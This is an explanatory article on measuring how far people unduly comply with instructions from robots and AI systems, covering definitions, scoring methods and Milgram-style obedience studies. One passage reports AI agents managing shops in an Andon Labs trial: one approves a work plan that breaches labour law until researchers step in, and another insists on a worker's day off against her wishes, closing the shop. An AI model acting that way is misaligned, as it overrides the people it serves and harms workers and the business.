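# Measuring Undue Compliance with Instructions from AI Systems

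## What counts as undue compliance with an AI

A person complies unduly with an AI when they do what a robot, chatbot or other automated system tells them to do despite having sufficient reason to refuse. Psychologists, economists and robotics researchers study this by having a machine give people instructions and recording who complies. The work descends from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Separate research covers whether machines obey humans, for instance when a user asks a chatbot to help with a fraud.

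One small experiment illustrates most of the distinctions needed to define undue compliance with an AI. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues asked volunteers to rename image files by hand, one after another, while a 58-centimetre humanoid robot with a child-like voice supervised them. When a volunteer tried to stop, the robot said, "Please continue. We need more data." If the volunteer insisted, it used increasingly firm phrases, ending with "The experiment requires that you continue." Two of the researchers write in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) that they had told all the volunteers three times, twice aloud and once in writing, that they were free to leave. Even so, 46% kept renaming files for the full 80 minutes.

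### What the machine does: instruct, request, advise, persuade, manipulate

Grammar alone does not settle whether the robot was giving orders, because "do this" can be either a command or counsel, as Hobbes pointed out in *Leviathan*. He distinguished the two by the reason given for complying. Someone who commands expects compliance simply because they will it, while someone who counsels appeals to the listener's benefit.

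The philosopher David Owens finds this too coarse, because a request also fits Hobbes's definition of a command. A friend who asks for help moving house offers the asking itself as a reason to help. In *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, Owens distinguishes commands from requests by what the speaker claims to do. A person giving a command claims to place the hearer under an obligation just by saying so, while a person making a request gives the hearer a reason to act. If the hearer is obliged to help the friend move, that obligation comes from the friendship. Advice also gives a reason, and a patient may even have a duty to follow a doctor's advice, perhaps for the family's sake, but the doctor did not create that duty by speaking.

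By this test, the robot moves from making requests to asserting obligations as its script goes on. "We need more data" gives a reason for a request, while "The experiment requires that you continue" presents staying as an obligation. Owens remarks that employers and teachers often leave it unclear whether they are requesting or obliging, and a scripted robot can do the same. For measurement, the most useful distinction is between an instruction, which demands that someone behave a certain way, and advice, which offers a view and leaves the choice open.

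Persuasion is broader than either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses the word for any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion gives the person facts and sound reasons to weigh. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, and deception is manipulation that works by deliberately causing false beliefs. Coercion differs from all of these because it forcibly restricts the person's options. However, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

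An instruction can also be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists continual nagging and making people doubt their own judgement as manipulative tactics. The file-renaming robot restarted its series of phrases each time a volunteer tried to leave, which is at least close to nagging. Some volunteers may have stayed because they felt bound to, and others because arguing was more tiring than renaming files, but the percentage who stayed includes both groups.

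### What the person does: comply, obey, conform, rely, trust

Compliance is doing what one is asked or told to do, for whatever reason. In *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction*, Boos, Herzog and colleagues add that the person must have been free to refuse and must have noticed and understood the request. So someone who leaves a building without hearing the robot at the door tell them to leave has not complied with it.

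Obedience is compliance with a source that the person sees as having authority, usually against the person's own inclination. Owens uses the word more strictly, for cases where the sense of obligation alone moves the person, and argues that obedience carries responsibility with it. A soldier who confiscates a car on orders can refer complaints to the officer. This is hard to carry over to a robot, which cannot answer for anything. Cormier and colleagues suspected that participants may pass the authority on to a person behind the machine, in a passage that IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes. A volunteer who seems to obey a robot may really be obeying the university. (There was in fact a person behind it: a hidden operator controlled the robot from the next room.)

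Conformity means bringing one's judgement or behaviour into line with that of others, and it can happen without a request. Researchers study it in separate experiments. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), for example, describes a study of moral decisions that divided 165 people among a control group, a group exposed to human influence and two groups exposed to an AI.

Compliance is most often confused with reliance and trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude towards a system and reliance as observable behaviour, such as adopting its recommendation. Over-reliance is accepting wrong AI advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Research on warning systems uses "reliance" much more narrowly, to mean doing nothing because no alarm has sounded, so figures from that field do not carry over directly.

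### Three standards of undueness

*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) reports experiments with robots that coached people through a tedious visual search. It applies the phrase "undue compliance" to robot requests that are unethical, immoral or illegal, or that lead to "undesired behaviors". The last item is vague because it doesn't specify who must find the behavior undesirable. A more usable definition is that compliance is undue when the complying person's own duties, interests or evidence gave them sufficient reason to refuse. Each of these three grounds provides a separate standard, and the same act of compliance can be undue by one standard but not by another.

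Under the harm standard, compliance is undue when it harms someone else. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, asked people to imagine that a robot says a nearby cleaning robot has malfunctioned and tells them to unplug its internet cable immediately. If the cleaning robot is actually working and somebody needs it, complying harms that person, even though the person who complies loses nothing and has seen no evidence against the robot's claim. It seems harsh to blame someone for a harm they could not foresee. The harm standard is easier to defend when the victim's distress is obvious, as it was to Milgram's volunteers.

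The cost standard applies when people give something up for no reason. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) showed participants 20 coins worth ten cents each, which vanished at one per second until the participant pressed a button. The instructions included a rule, attributed to ChatGPT, to wait until a sign on the screen changed. Waiting cost $1.20, breaking the rule carried no penalty, and nobody else gained or lost. Of those given the ChatGPT rule, 64.3% followed it. Doing so harmed no one and contradicted no evidence, because the rule made no factual claim. Whether they acted for no reason is open to argument. Suri and colleagues consider two motives besides gain and concern for others: respect for rules as such, and a wish to meet other people's expectations. A participant who thinks following rules is worth $1.20 has a reason to wait.

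Under the evidence standard, whether compliance is undue depends on what the person had seen. In a simulated emergency staged by Robinette and colleagues and described by Weerawardhana and colleagues, participants first watched a robot perform badly. When the alarm sounded, they followed it towards a back exit even though a real fire exit was available. Their compliance looked undue because they had seen the robot perform badly, although nobody else was harmed and they had a good reason to leave the building.

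The file-renaming volunteers are harder to classify. They believed that the researchers needed the data, so the boring work was not obviously pointless. Some said afterwards that they had carried on despite thinking the robot might be broken. By the evidence standard, they complied unduly, while volunteers who spent the same 80 minutes on the same files without that suspicion did not. An experimenter counting undue compliance therefore has to say which standard applies and, if it is the evidence standard, find out what each participant believed.

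### Why a high compliance rate proves little

Most instructions deserve to be followed. *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (Darwall, 2011) summarises the best-known account of when deferring is justified, by the philosopher Joseph Raz. On this account, one person normally has authority over another if the other would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by treating the first person's directives as binding. For a machine, the test applies to its instructions as a whole. Suppose a hospital system gives the right instruction 95 times in 100, and a nurse deciding alone would be right 80 times. By always following the system, the nurse would make 5 mistakes instead of 20. Each of those 5 looks like a failure of judgement on its own, but following the system was still the better policy unless the nurse had some way of telling which 5 instructions were wrong.

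Darwall objects that the benefits of deferring to someone are the wrong kind of reason for their authority, because the fact that you would do better by listening to them does not give them the right to demand it. Suri and colleagues make a related point that people may treat AI as a useful tool without thinking it is entitled to tell them what to do. The objection matters for obedience in Owens's sense, but it does not change the calculation of whether deferring is beneficial. It also does not justify counting every refusal as a success, since a nurse who overrides a correct instruction has also made an error.

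A study therefore needs to show whether people can tell good instructions from bad. Raees and Papangelis argue that agreement with an AI cannot show this, because a high rate of agreement may come from an accurate system, an uncritical user or both. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) analyzes compliance separately for when an AI helper was right and when it was wrong. Some participants who received explanations with the helper's decisions were more likely to comply with wrong advice when the helper was overconfident, and less likely when its confidence was well calibrated.

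Some people would have done what the AI told them to do anyway. To account for this, Boos and colleagues propose comparing the share of people who act after a robot's cue with the share who act without it. If the cue makes the action less common, they call the effect reactance, the urge to regain a freedom that seems threatened. Without this baseline, a study of a robot that tells people to leave a burning building would count those who were already leaving as complying with the robot.

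### Why compliance is not a measure of trust

Many robot studies assume that people who comply with a robot trust it. Robinette and colleagues asked their participants afterwards whether the decision to use the robot showed that they trusted it. Weerawardhana and colleagues suspected that this wording suggested the answer, so they asked "Why did you comply?" instead.

Three pilot studies used the same three scenes. In one, a robot interrupts a fire alarm to say "Please follow me to the assembly point." In another, it asks people to place a driver's licence or other identification on its back. In the third, it asks them to unplug the cable. For the first pilot, 46 people at a university watched videos of two robots, one roughly human-shaped and the other a box on wheels, and said in interviews what they would do. In the fire scene, 93% said they would follow the human-like robot and 79% the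 box. For the identification request, the figures fell to 25% and 38%.

People mentioned trust in their answers, along with many other things. Some invented a purpose for the robot, such as checking that visitors were supposed to be there. One person was ready to listen because it reminded them of the clever little robots in *Star Wars*. Others responded to its broad shoulders, which made it look like a policeman. In the second pilot, 50 people online ranked different assurances the robot might give. For the fire and the cable, their most common first choice was for the robot to repeat the instruction without justifying it.

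The answers about the fire are the strongest evidence against equating compliance with trust. In the third pilot, 94% of the 50 participants said they would follow the robot, and one wrote, "I have no idea where else i would be expected to go". Weerawardhana and colleagues take up an older idea in automation research, that people show trust by making a risky choice, so they must feel both the risk and the freedom to choose. In a fire the risk is so great that people hardly feel they have a choice. In the cable scene they have a choice but seem to feel little risk. Only the request for identification combined risk and choice, and most people refused it.

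These answers were about imagined situations, and they varied with the method. Between 66% and 88% of the people who watched the videos said they would have pulled out the cable, compared with 32% in the online third pilot. The percentages are therefore little guide to how people behave in front of a real robot. The argument about choice still holds, because it depends only on the fact that people give reasons other than trust. It also means that people in the evacuation who followed a robot with a bad record may have had misplaced confidence in it, or may only have been frightened and unable to see anything better to do.

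### Why the question has become practical

Until recently, robots gave people orders mostly in laboratory experiments. Suri and colleagues now describe AI systems as moving rapidly from supporting decisions to directing behaviour. People also ask chatbots about health and money, which is why Akbulut and colleagues chose those domains for their trials of manipulation, along with public policy.

Some people already have an AI manager. In April 2026 the company Andon Labs put one AI agent, Luna, in charge of a shop in San Francisco and another, Mona, in charge of a café in Stockholm. The agents advertise jobs, interview applicants by telephone, set pay and draw up shifts, according to Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026), a Chinese account of the trial. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude fired an employee at the San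 Francisco shop.

The two agents granted all 26 requests for leave, so harshness was not the main problem. Luna approved one worker's plan to work every day for a month, which breached local labour law, and the human researchers stepped in. Another worker asked for a day off to attend a friend's graduation, then decided it would be better to work because no colleague could cover the shift. Luna insisted on the day off, and the shop stayed shut. The worker lost nothing by complying, but the closure hurt the business.

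## How compliance is turned into a number

Researchers score compliance in at least six ways, and one session can score high on one measure and low on another. A volunteer who argues with a robot for an hour but never leaves has complied fully if researchers record only whether people quit, but scores low if they count objections or measure how much pressure the volunteer needed.

### How far people go

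The simplest measure is the full-compliance share, which is the number of participants who carry out every demand divided by the number who took part. Milgram (1963) used a simulated shock generator with 30 marked levels, from 15 to 450 volts, and had volunteers move up through the levels. According to Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times*, 26 of 40 reached the top in the first experiment he reported, so the share was 65%.

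The 65% figure counts only volunteers who reached the top of the scale, so one who refused at 435 volts is treated the same as one who refused at 15. The figure also depends on where the scale ends. If the generator had stopped at 300 volts, it would have been the same or higher. Volunteers could also reach the top without doing everything the experimenter asked. PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026) describes how David Kaposi and David Sumeghy questioned whether the "obedient" volunteers had followed the memory-test procedure that served as the cover story. Someone who pressed every switch but skipped the memory questions would have ignored some instructions and still counted towards the 65%.

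The break-off point, the step at which a participant refuses to go on, keeps more of the information. Averaging it throws much of that away again. Suppose everyone in group A completes 20 steps and then refuses, while in group B two-thirds complete all 30 and the rest refuse at the start. Both groups average 20 steps, but nobody in group A went to the end. It is safer to report the share of people still complying after each step:

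$$S(k) = \frac{\text{participants who complete at least } k \text{ steps}}{\text{all participants}}$$

On Milgram's scale, S(30) is the share of participants who continued to the last step. Each step adds the same number of volts, but there is no reason to think the steps are equally hard to take.

The number of prods measures how much pressure a person needed, but doesn't show on its own whether they complied. A volunteer who gives in at the last scripted phrase has the same count as one who walks out after hearing it. The count also depends on how repeated phrases are treated. The file-renaming robot restarted its phrases at each new objection, so someone who objected five times and gave in each time at the second phrase would have heard ten prods but never got past the second phrase of the script. A researcher could defensibly report either ten or two.

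The time people continue after first wanting to stop comes closest to obedience as defined earlier, because it covers only what they do against their own inclination. Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please continue, we need more data*, counted people who carried on with a tedious task under a robot's direction after they had expressed a desire to stop. The simplest formula subtracts the time of the first objection from the time of leaving, but it gives people who object late a low score even if they stay to the end. In an 80-minute session, a volunteer who objects at minute 10 and leaves at minute 45 scores 35 minutes, while one who objects at minute 75 and never leaves early scores 5. Dividing by the time that remained at the first objection corrects this, giving 50% and 100%. No correction helps with people who never object, because some are content and others are too shy to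 speak up.

### How far advice moves an estimate

When an AI offers a number instead of an order, researchers usually compute the weight of advice, which *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) credits to Harvey and Fischer's work of 1997:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A saver thinks she needs to put aside $200 a month, the AI advises $300, and she settles on $250. Her weight of advice is the $50 she moved divided by the $100 gap between the AI's figure and her first estimate, or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) interprets the weight, w, by assuming that people average the two estimates according to how precise they think each one is. Under that assumption, they consider the advice w/(1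 − w) times as precise as their own first estimate, so 0.5 means equally precise and 0.75 means three times as precise.

The first estimate is essential. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that someone whose final answer is close to the AI's may have moved a long way towards it or started near it, and only the weight of advice distinguishes the two cases.

The fraction behaves badly when the first estimate is close to the advice. If the AI had advised $202 and the saver had gone to $210, her weight would be 5, and if it had advised exactly $200 the weight would be undefined. Researchers often pull stray values back to the range from 0 to 1, as *GPT has become financially literate* did. That tames the average, but it turns a person who moved away from the advice into one who merely ignored it. Averages can mislead even without stray values, since 0.5 may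 mean that everyone went halfway or that half the people adopted the advice and half did nothing. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) therefore analyses separately how often people change their answer and how far they move when they do. (Anyone copying the formula should check it first. Raees and Papangelis print it upside down in an appendix, so that ignoring advice altogether means dividing by zero.)

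Weight of advice measures influence, and it is a poor substitute for a measure of compliance with instructions. People can move halfway towards someone else's estimate, and doing so is often sensible, but an instruction to unplug a cable is either followed or not.

### What people say they did or would do

Self-reported compliance is either the share of people who say they would follow an instruction or a rating they give afterwards. It is inexpensive and lets researchers ask about situations they could not safely create, such as fires. But it is unstable, and answers about unplugging a cleaning robot differed widely between Weerawardhana and colleagues' pilot studies.

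Ratings of trust have a different weakness. Raees and Papangelis note that people can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. Of the 22 studies of reliance in their review, 20 collected ratings of some kind as well as measuring behaviour, but the ratings could not show whether people had relied on the AI when they should have.

Researchers still need self-reports for the evidence standard, which turns on what each participant had noticed.

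### When the AI can be right or wrong

Suppose an AI gives 100 recommendations, 75 of them correct, and a person follows 75. If the person follows the 75 correct ones, every decision is correct. If the person instead overrides 25 correct ones and follows the 25 wrong ones, only 50 decisions are correct. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the general point that the range of possible accuracy is widest when people follow the AI exactly as often as it is correct.

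Researchers sort decisions into four outcomes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) did this for 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. They had help from an AI that was correct on 75% of the listings. One group saw only the AI's verdict. Another also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation for each.

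| Outcome | AI | Person | Verdict only | Fullest display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct adherence | right | follows | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Detrimental override | right | overrides | 24.2% | 17.0% |
| Detrimental adherence | wrong | follows | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Corrective override | wrong | overrides | 10.9% | 8.9% |

Correct decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9% with the fullest display, but people also followed more of the AI's wrong verdicts, so the increase doesn't necessarily reflect better judgement. Both groups would have done better by always agreeing with the AI, which was right 75% of the time.

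The choice of denominator can distort these outcomes. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as the number of times people change a correct answer to a wrong one because of the AI, divided by the number of times they and the AI initially disagreed. Suppose people adopt the AI's answer in half of all disagreements, whether or not it is right. If the AI is wrong in 50 of 100 disagreements, their over-reliance is 25%. If it is wrong in 10 of 100, their over-reliance is 5%, although they defer to it just as readily. Dividing by only the disagreements in which the AI was wrong gives 50% in both cases.

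The same four outcomes apply to instructions, with "ought to be followed" in place of "right". Before anyone takes part, the experimenter has to decide which instructions ought to be followed, using the harm, cost or evidence standard.

### Telling good instructions from bad ones

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how well a person or device picks out signals from noise, splits the four outcomes into two quantities. Treat a good instruction as the signal and a bad one as noise. The hit rate H is the share of good instructions a person follows, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of bad instructions they follow. Then

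$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80%, −0.84 for 20%. The quantity d′ measures the ability to tell good instructions from bad ones. The quantity c measures general readiness to say yes, and it is negative for people who lean towards yes.

Someone who follows 80% of good instructions and 20% of bad ones has a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. Someone who follows 80% of both has a d′ of 0 and a c of −0.84. An experimenter who gave only good instructions could not tell these two people apart.

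Applying the formulas to the used-car figures, pooled over all participants, gives a d′ of 0.31 with the verdict alone and 0.38 with the fullest display, while c goes from −0.31 to −0.56. The fuller display mostly made people more willing to agree, as Mishra and colleagues also concluded.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied the same formulas to ten datasets covering more than 41,000 human decisions, from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. They counted only cases in which the person's own answer differed from the AI's, and found that people took correct advice 34% of the time and incorrect advice 20% of the time. These rates give a d′ of about 0.43, close to the used-car result, but a c of about +0.63, a clear lean towards rejecting the advice. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough. Still, some of the gap in c must come from the counting,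 because the used-car study counted participants as "following" the AI even when they would have reached the same verdict alone. Including those cases can change whether people look too deferential or too stubborn.

d′ has no finite value for people who follow every instruction or none, because z of 100% is infinity and z of 0% is negative infinity. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses the standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of instructions followed and 1 to the total number of instructions. A person who follows 10 good instructions out of 10 then has a hit rate of 10.5/11, or 95%. With so few instructions, the correction strongly affects d′.

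A tendency to comply is not necessarily a fault. The theory also gives the best threshold for complying, usually written β. This is how many times more likely the evidence should be if the instruction is good than if it is bad before a person complies.

$$\beta_{\text{best}} = \frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})} \times \frac{\text{cost of following a bad instruction}}{\text{cost of refusing a good one}}$$

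If nine instructions in ten are good, and following a bad one is as harmful as rejecting a good one, the threshold is 0.11 and a person should comply unless the evidence is strongly against the instruction. If following a bad instruction does 30 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the threshold rises to 3.3 and the person should require positive evidence before complying, even though the AI is as accurate as before. According to *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020), people typically shift their threshold too little when probabilities and stakes change, a tendency called "sluggish beta". Some undue compliance may therefore be a habit that works well for routine instructions but persists when the stakes rise.

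These measures can't be computed for an experiment that contains only bad instructions. Milgram's experimenter told volunteers to shock a protesting victim but gave them no comparable instructions that they should have followed. Their scores therefore give F (how often they followed bad instructions) but not H (how often they followed good ones), so a volunteer who obeys anyone about anything looks the same as one who is usually discerning but failed this time.

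### Obeying an alarm and trusting its silence

Some machines give instructions only when something is wrong. A smoke detector orders people out of the building perhaps once a year, and for the rest of the year its silence tells them they can stay. Research on warning systems measures the two responses separately. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define compliance as the tendency to act when the alarm sounds and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting while it is silent:

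$$\text{compliance} = P(\text{act} \mid \text{alarm}), \qquad \text{reliance} = P(\text{do not act} \mid \text{silence})$$

In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance, because they give users reason to doubt the alarm when it sounds, while missed dangers should reduce reliance, because they give users reason to doubt it when it is silent. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) describes an ideal user who keeps two thresholds and switches between them depending on whether the alarm has sounded.

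Real users mix up compliance (responding to an alarm) and reliance (trusting its silence). Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students track a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. Some had a synthetic voice to alert them. For one group, it caught all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms. These students agreed with 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones, so they were checking the gauge before responding. They also tracked the target worse than students with a perfect alarm, even while the voice was silent. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they didn't need to watch the gauge during silence. The false alarms had reduced their trust in both the alarms and the silence.

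Meyer and colleagues found the same asymmetry in response times and in the thresholds people set. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, but misses did not affect compliance. Participants' ratings did not show the effect of false alarms on reliance, so a study that used only self-reports would not have detected it.

P(act | alarm) can also be high when the alarm is uninformative. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students kept responding throughout the experiment to warnings that carried no information. People should act equally often with or without such a warning, so the difference between P(act | alarm) and P(act | no alarm) measures its undue influence.

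### The instruction effect and the source effect

That comparison, extended from alarms to any instruction, gives the first of two differences that a study of undue compliance needs. The instruction effect is the change in behaviour that an AI's instruction produces:

$$\text{instruction effect} = P(\text{act} \mid \text{AI instructs}) - P(\text{act} \mid \text{no instruction})$$

The source effect is the change that comes from having an AI give the instruction instead of a human:

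$$\text{source effect} = P(\text{act} \mid \text{AI instructs}) - P(\text{act} \mid \text{human instructs})$$

In an invented example, an office building has a sign-in form with an optional box for the visitor's date of birth. The building has no use for the information, and a leak would expose visitors to identity theft. Researchers randomly assign visitors to three groups: one gets the form alone, one hears a receptionist say "Fill in every box", and one hears the same words from an AI on a screen.

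| What the visitor hears | Share who give their date of birth |
|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline arm) | 48% |
| Instruction from a receptionist | 80% |
| Instruction from an AI | 80% |

Raw compliance with the AI is 80%, which is the figure for the building's data-protection officer, who wants to know how many dates of birth will end up on file. Since 48% of visitors hand over their details unprompted, the instruction effect is 32 percentage points. This is the figure for someone deciding whether to delete the instruction. The source effect is zero because the AI has as much influence on visitors as the receptionist does, so a manager who replaces the receptionist with the screen should expect no change.

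Berger and colleagues rescale the instruction effect by dividing the actual change by the largest change possible. Here 52% of visitors would have left the box empty without the instruction, so it changed what 32/52 of them did, or about 62%. This helps compare instructions with different baselines, but it assumes that the instruction put nobody off. If the instruction led 40 of every 100 visitors to comply and annoyed 8 others into leaving the box empty, the difference would still be 32 points. Berger and colleagues also set negative ratios to zero, which would hide reactance altogether.

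Opposite reactions in different groups can also cancel out. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, compared an AI that advised on every financial decision with one that sometimes withheld advice. Withholding advice made self-rated experts more likely to accept the advice it did give, and tended to make self-rated novices less likely to. The experts' acceptance also declined over repeated decisions, although the advice was always sound, so measured acceptance depends partly on how long the experiment lasts.

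The alarm studies show why a silent AI on the screen could distort the baseline. Visitors may take its silence to mean that they can leave the optional box empty, which would lower the baseline and make the instruction effect look larger than it is. A baseline arm with no AI in sight avoids this.

The source effect depends on which human serves as the comparison. In Cormier and colleagues' file-renaming experiment, 46% of participants kept working for the robot and 86% for a human, a source effect of −40 points. Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It* describes the human as a 27-year-old man in a lab coat, so the 40-point gap includes the effects of the coat and of the robot's small size and childlike voice, as well as the effect of its being a machine. The experiment also can't measure an instruction effect, because it had no group that renamed files without a supervisor telling them to continue.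 When a source effect is near zero, as in the office building, researchers need an equivalence test before calling the two sources interchangeable.

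## Obedience experiments with human authorities

In Cormier and colleagues' study, a man in a lab coat supervised the comparison group, and the robot used scripted phrases. Both the man's role and the phrases go back to Stanley Milgram's experiments of 1961 and 1962.

### Milgram's procedure

Milgram (1963) describes the first version in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*. He recruited 40 men from the New Haven area for what he called a study of memory. Each man met two people who worked for Milgram. A stern biology teacher in a grey technician's coat played the experimenter, and a mild-mannered accountant posed as a second volunteer. The two "volunteers" drew slips of paper to decide who would teach and who would learn, but both slips read "Teacher", so the real volunteer always got that role.

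The experimenter strapped the accountant who played the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. The experimenter said the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent damage. He then seated the teacher at a generator with 30 switches, marked up to 450 volts. Their labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The teacher received a 45-volt shock as a sample, which was the only real shock the generator delivered.

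The teacher tested the learner on pairs of words. After each wrong answer he had to announce the voltage, press the switch and move up one step. The learner followed a script with about three wrong answers for every right one. He made no protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and was silent from then on. The experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer.

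If a teacher balked, the experimenter used up to four prods in order. He began with "Please continue" or "Please go on". If that failed, he said, "The experiment requires that you continue." Next he told the teacher that carrying on was essential, and his last prod was, "You have no other choice, you must go on." He started again from the first prod at each new hesitation, and ended the session if the teacher still refused after the fourth.

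In the experiment, 65% of the men went to 450 volts. Fourteen psychology students at Yale had predicted, on average, that about 1% of people would. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, and 9 of the 14 who refused to continue did so just after the learner pounded on the wall. Many of the men sweated, trembled and stuttered, and 14 had fits of nervous laughter.

Milgram adjusted the procedure in pilot sessions before he got the 65% figure. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, he replaced the label "LETHAL" with "XXX" and dropped a pledge to obey. *Manufacturing Pessimism* presents such changes as a way to produce high compliance. But Milgram also made changes to reduce it. When participants could neither see nor hear the learner, virtually all of them went to the end, so he added the pounding to get a spread of results. The 65% figure is therefore weak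 evidence about people in general, and the differences between versions are more informative.

### What raised and lowered obedience

Milgram ran 23 versions in all. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled the 21 in which obeying meant going to 450 volts. Of 740 participants, 323 went that far, or 43.6%. The rate varied enormously between versions:

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
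|---|---|
| Learner in next room, pounds on wall | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Learner in next room, cries out | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Learner in same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Participant holds learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Experimenter leaves the room, gives a phone number | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Two fellow teachers urge the participant on | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
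| Someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Two experimenters disagree | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

The last row is the closest the series has to a baseline arm, and it indicates that few participants would have gone to 450 volts of their own accord. Subtracting its rate from that of the otherwise similar version in which the learner cries out gives an instruction effect of 60 percentage points.

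Haslam and colleagues coded the versions of Milgram's experiment for 14 features and estimated the separate effect of each on obedience. Eight had a reliable effect, and the strongest was whether the experimenter explicitly ordered higher shocks. The setting made no reliable difference, although textbooks often report that obedience fell when Milgram moved from Yale to a dingy office in the industrial city of Bridgeport. Even when a supposed fellow volunteer, rather than a scientist, took charge and chose the shock levels, 11 of 20 participants went to the end.

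Several features appeared in only one version, so the analysis cannot separate their effects from those of anything else unique to that version. The groups were also small. Milgram ran one script twice with different actors, and 65% obeyed the first time and 50% the second, a gap that chance could easily produce with 40 people in each group.

### Shorter versions since 2009

Ethical objections now rule out the full procedure. In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger introduced a shortened version, often called "obedience lite", that stops at 150 volts. Uzelac and Yang explain in *Obedience to Authority* that he copied a version in which the learner protests aloud at 150 volts, and that most of Milgram's participants who continued past that point went on to the end. Burger found that 70% of his participants were willing to continue, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's, a difference that was not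 statistically significant.

Burger also had some participants watch another person refuse, and these participants obeyed as often as the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the 10% obedience rate in Milgram's version where two other teachers refused, unless one person refusing is too few to reduce obedience.

Dariusz Dolinski and Tomasz Grzyb have used the short procedure in a series of studies in Poland. In a 2015 experiment with colleagues, 90% of participants pressed all ten switches. Dolinski and Grzyb later varied whether the experimenter and the learner were each in the room with the participant, testing 40 people in each of the four combinations. The experimenter's presence increased obedience and the learner's presence reduced it.

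The pair also pointed out that Milgram's "teacher" never taught anything. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), they had 40 participants spend eight minutes teaching the learner pairs of syllables before testing him, while another 40 only tested him. Of those who taught him, 77.5% pressed all ten switches, compared with 90% of the others. They think the difference is real, but it was not statistically significant, and in their own Bayesian analysis the data were about seven times more probable if teaching had no effect on who finished. The experimenter had to prod the teachers significantly more often, but that may be because they had spent time with the learner, not because they felt responsible for his mistakes.

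Petrova (2026), in *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication*, compared obedience to a male and a female professor and reports that 90% of participants fully obeyed the man and 88% the woman. With 40 people in each group, the true rate for the woman could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 points lower than the man's to 11 points higher. In an online follow-up, nearly 800 people imagined the same scene and said when they would stop. The professor's gender made no difference to the average stopping point.

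Obedience rates near 90% leave little room to detect anything that increases obedience. The rates are this high partly because the short procedure stops so early. In Milgram's first experiment, all 40 men continued past 150 volts, so the short procedure would have produced a rate of 100%.

### Comparing countries

Milgram expected Germans to give stronger shocks than Americans, according to Scientific American. Later work gives little support for large national differences. Thomas Blass, a psychologist who reviewed the replications, put the average rate of full obedience at about 61% in American studies and 66% elsewhere.

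The procedures differed too much for a five-point gap to be meaningful. Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris count 20 replications around the world that follow the original with varying fidelity in *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism* (Scientific American). In one, participants made discouraging remarks to job applicants until the applicants failed a test. In another, game-show contestants shocked each other in front of a studio audience. Changes in procedure also moved the obedience rate from 2.5% to 92.5% in Milgram's own experiments at Yale.

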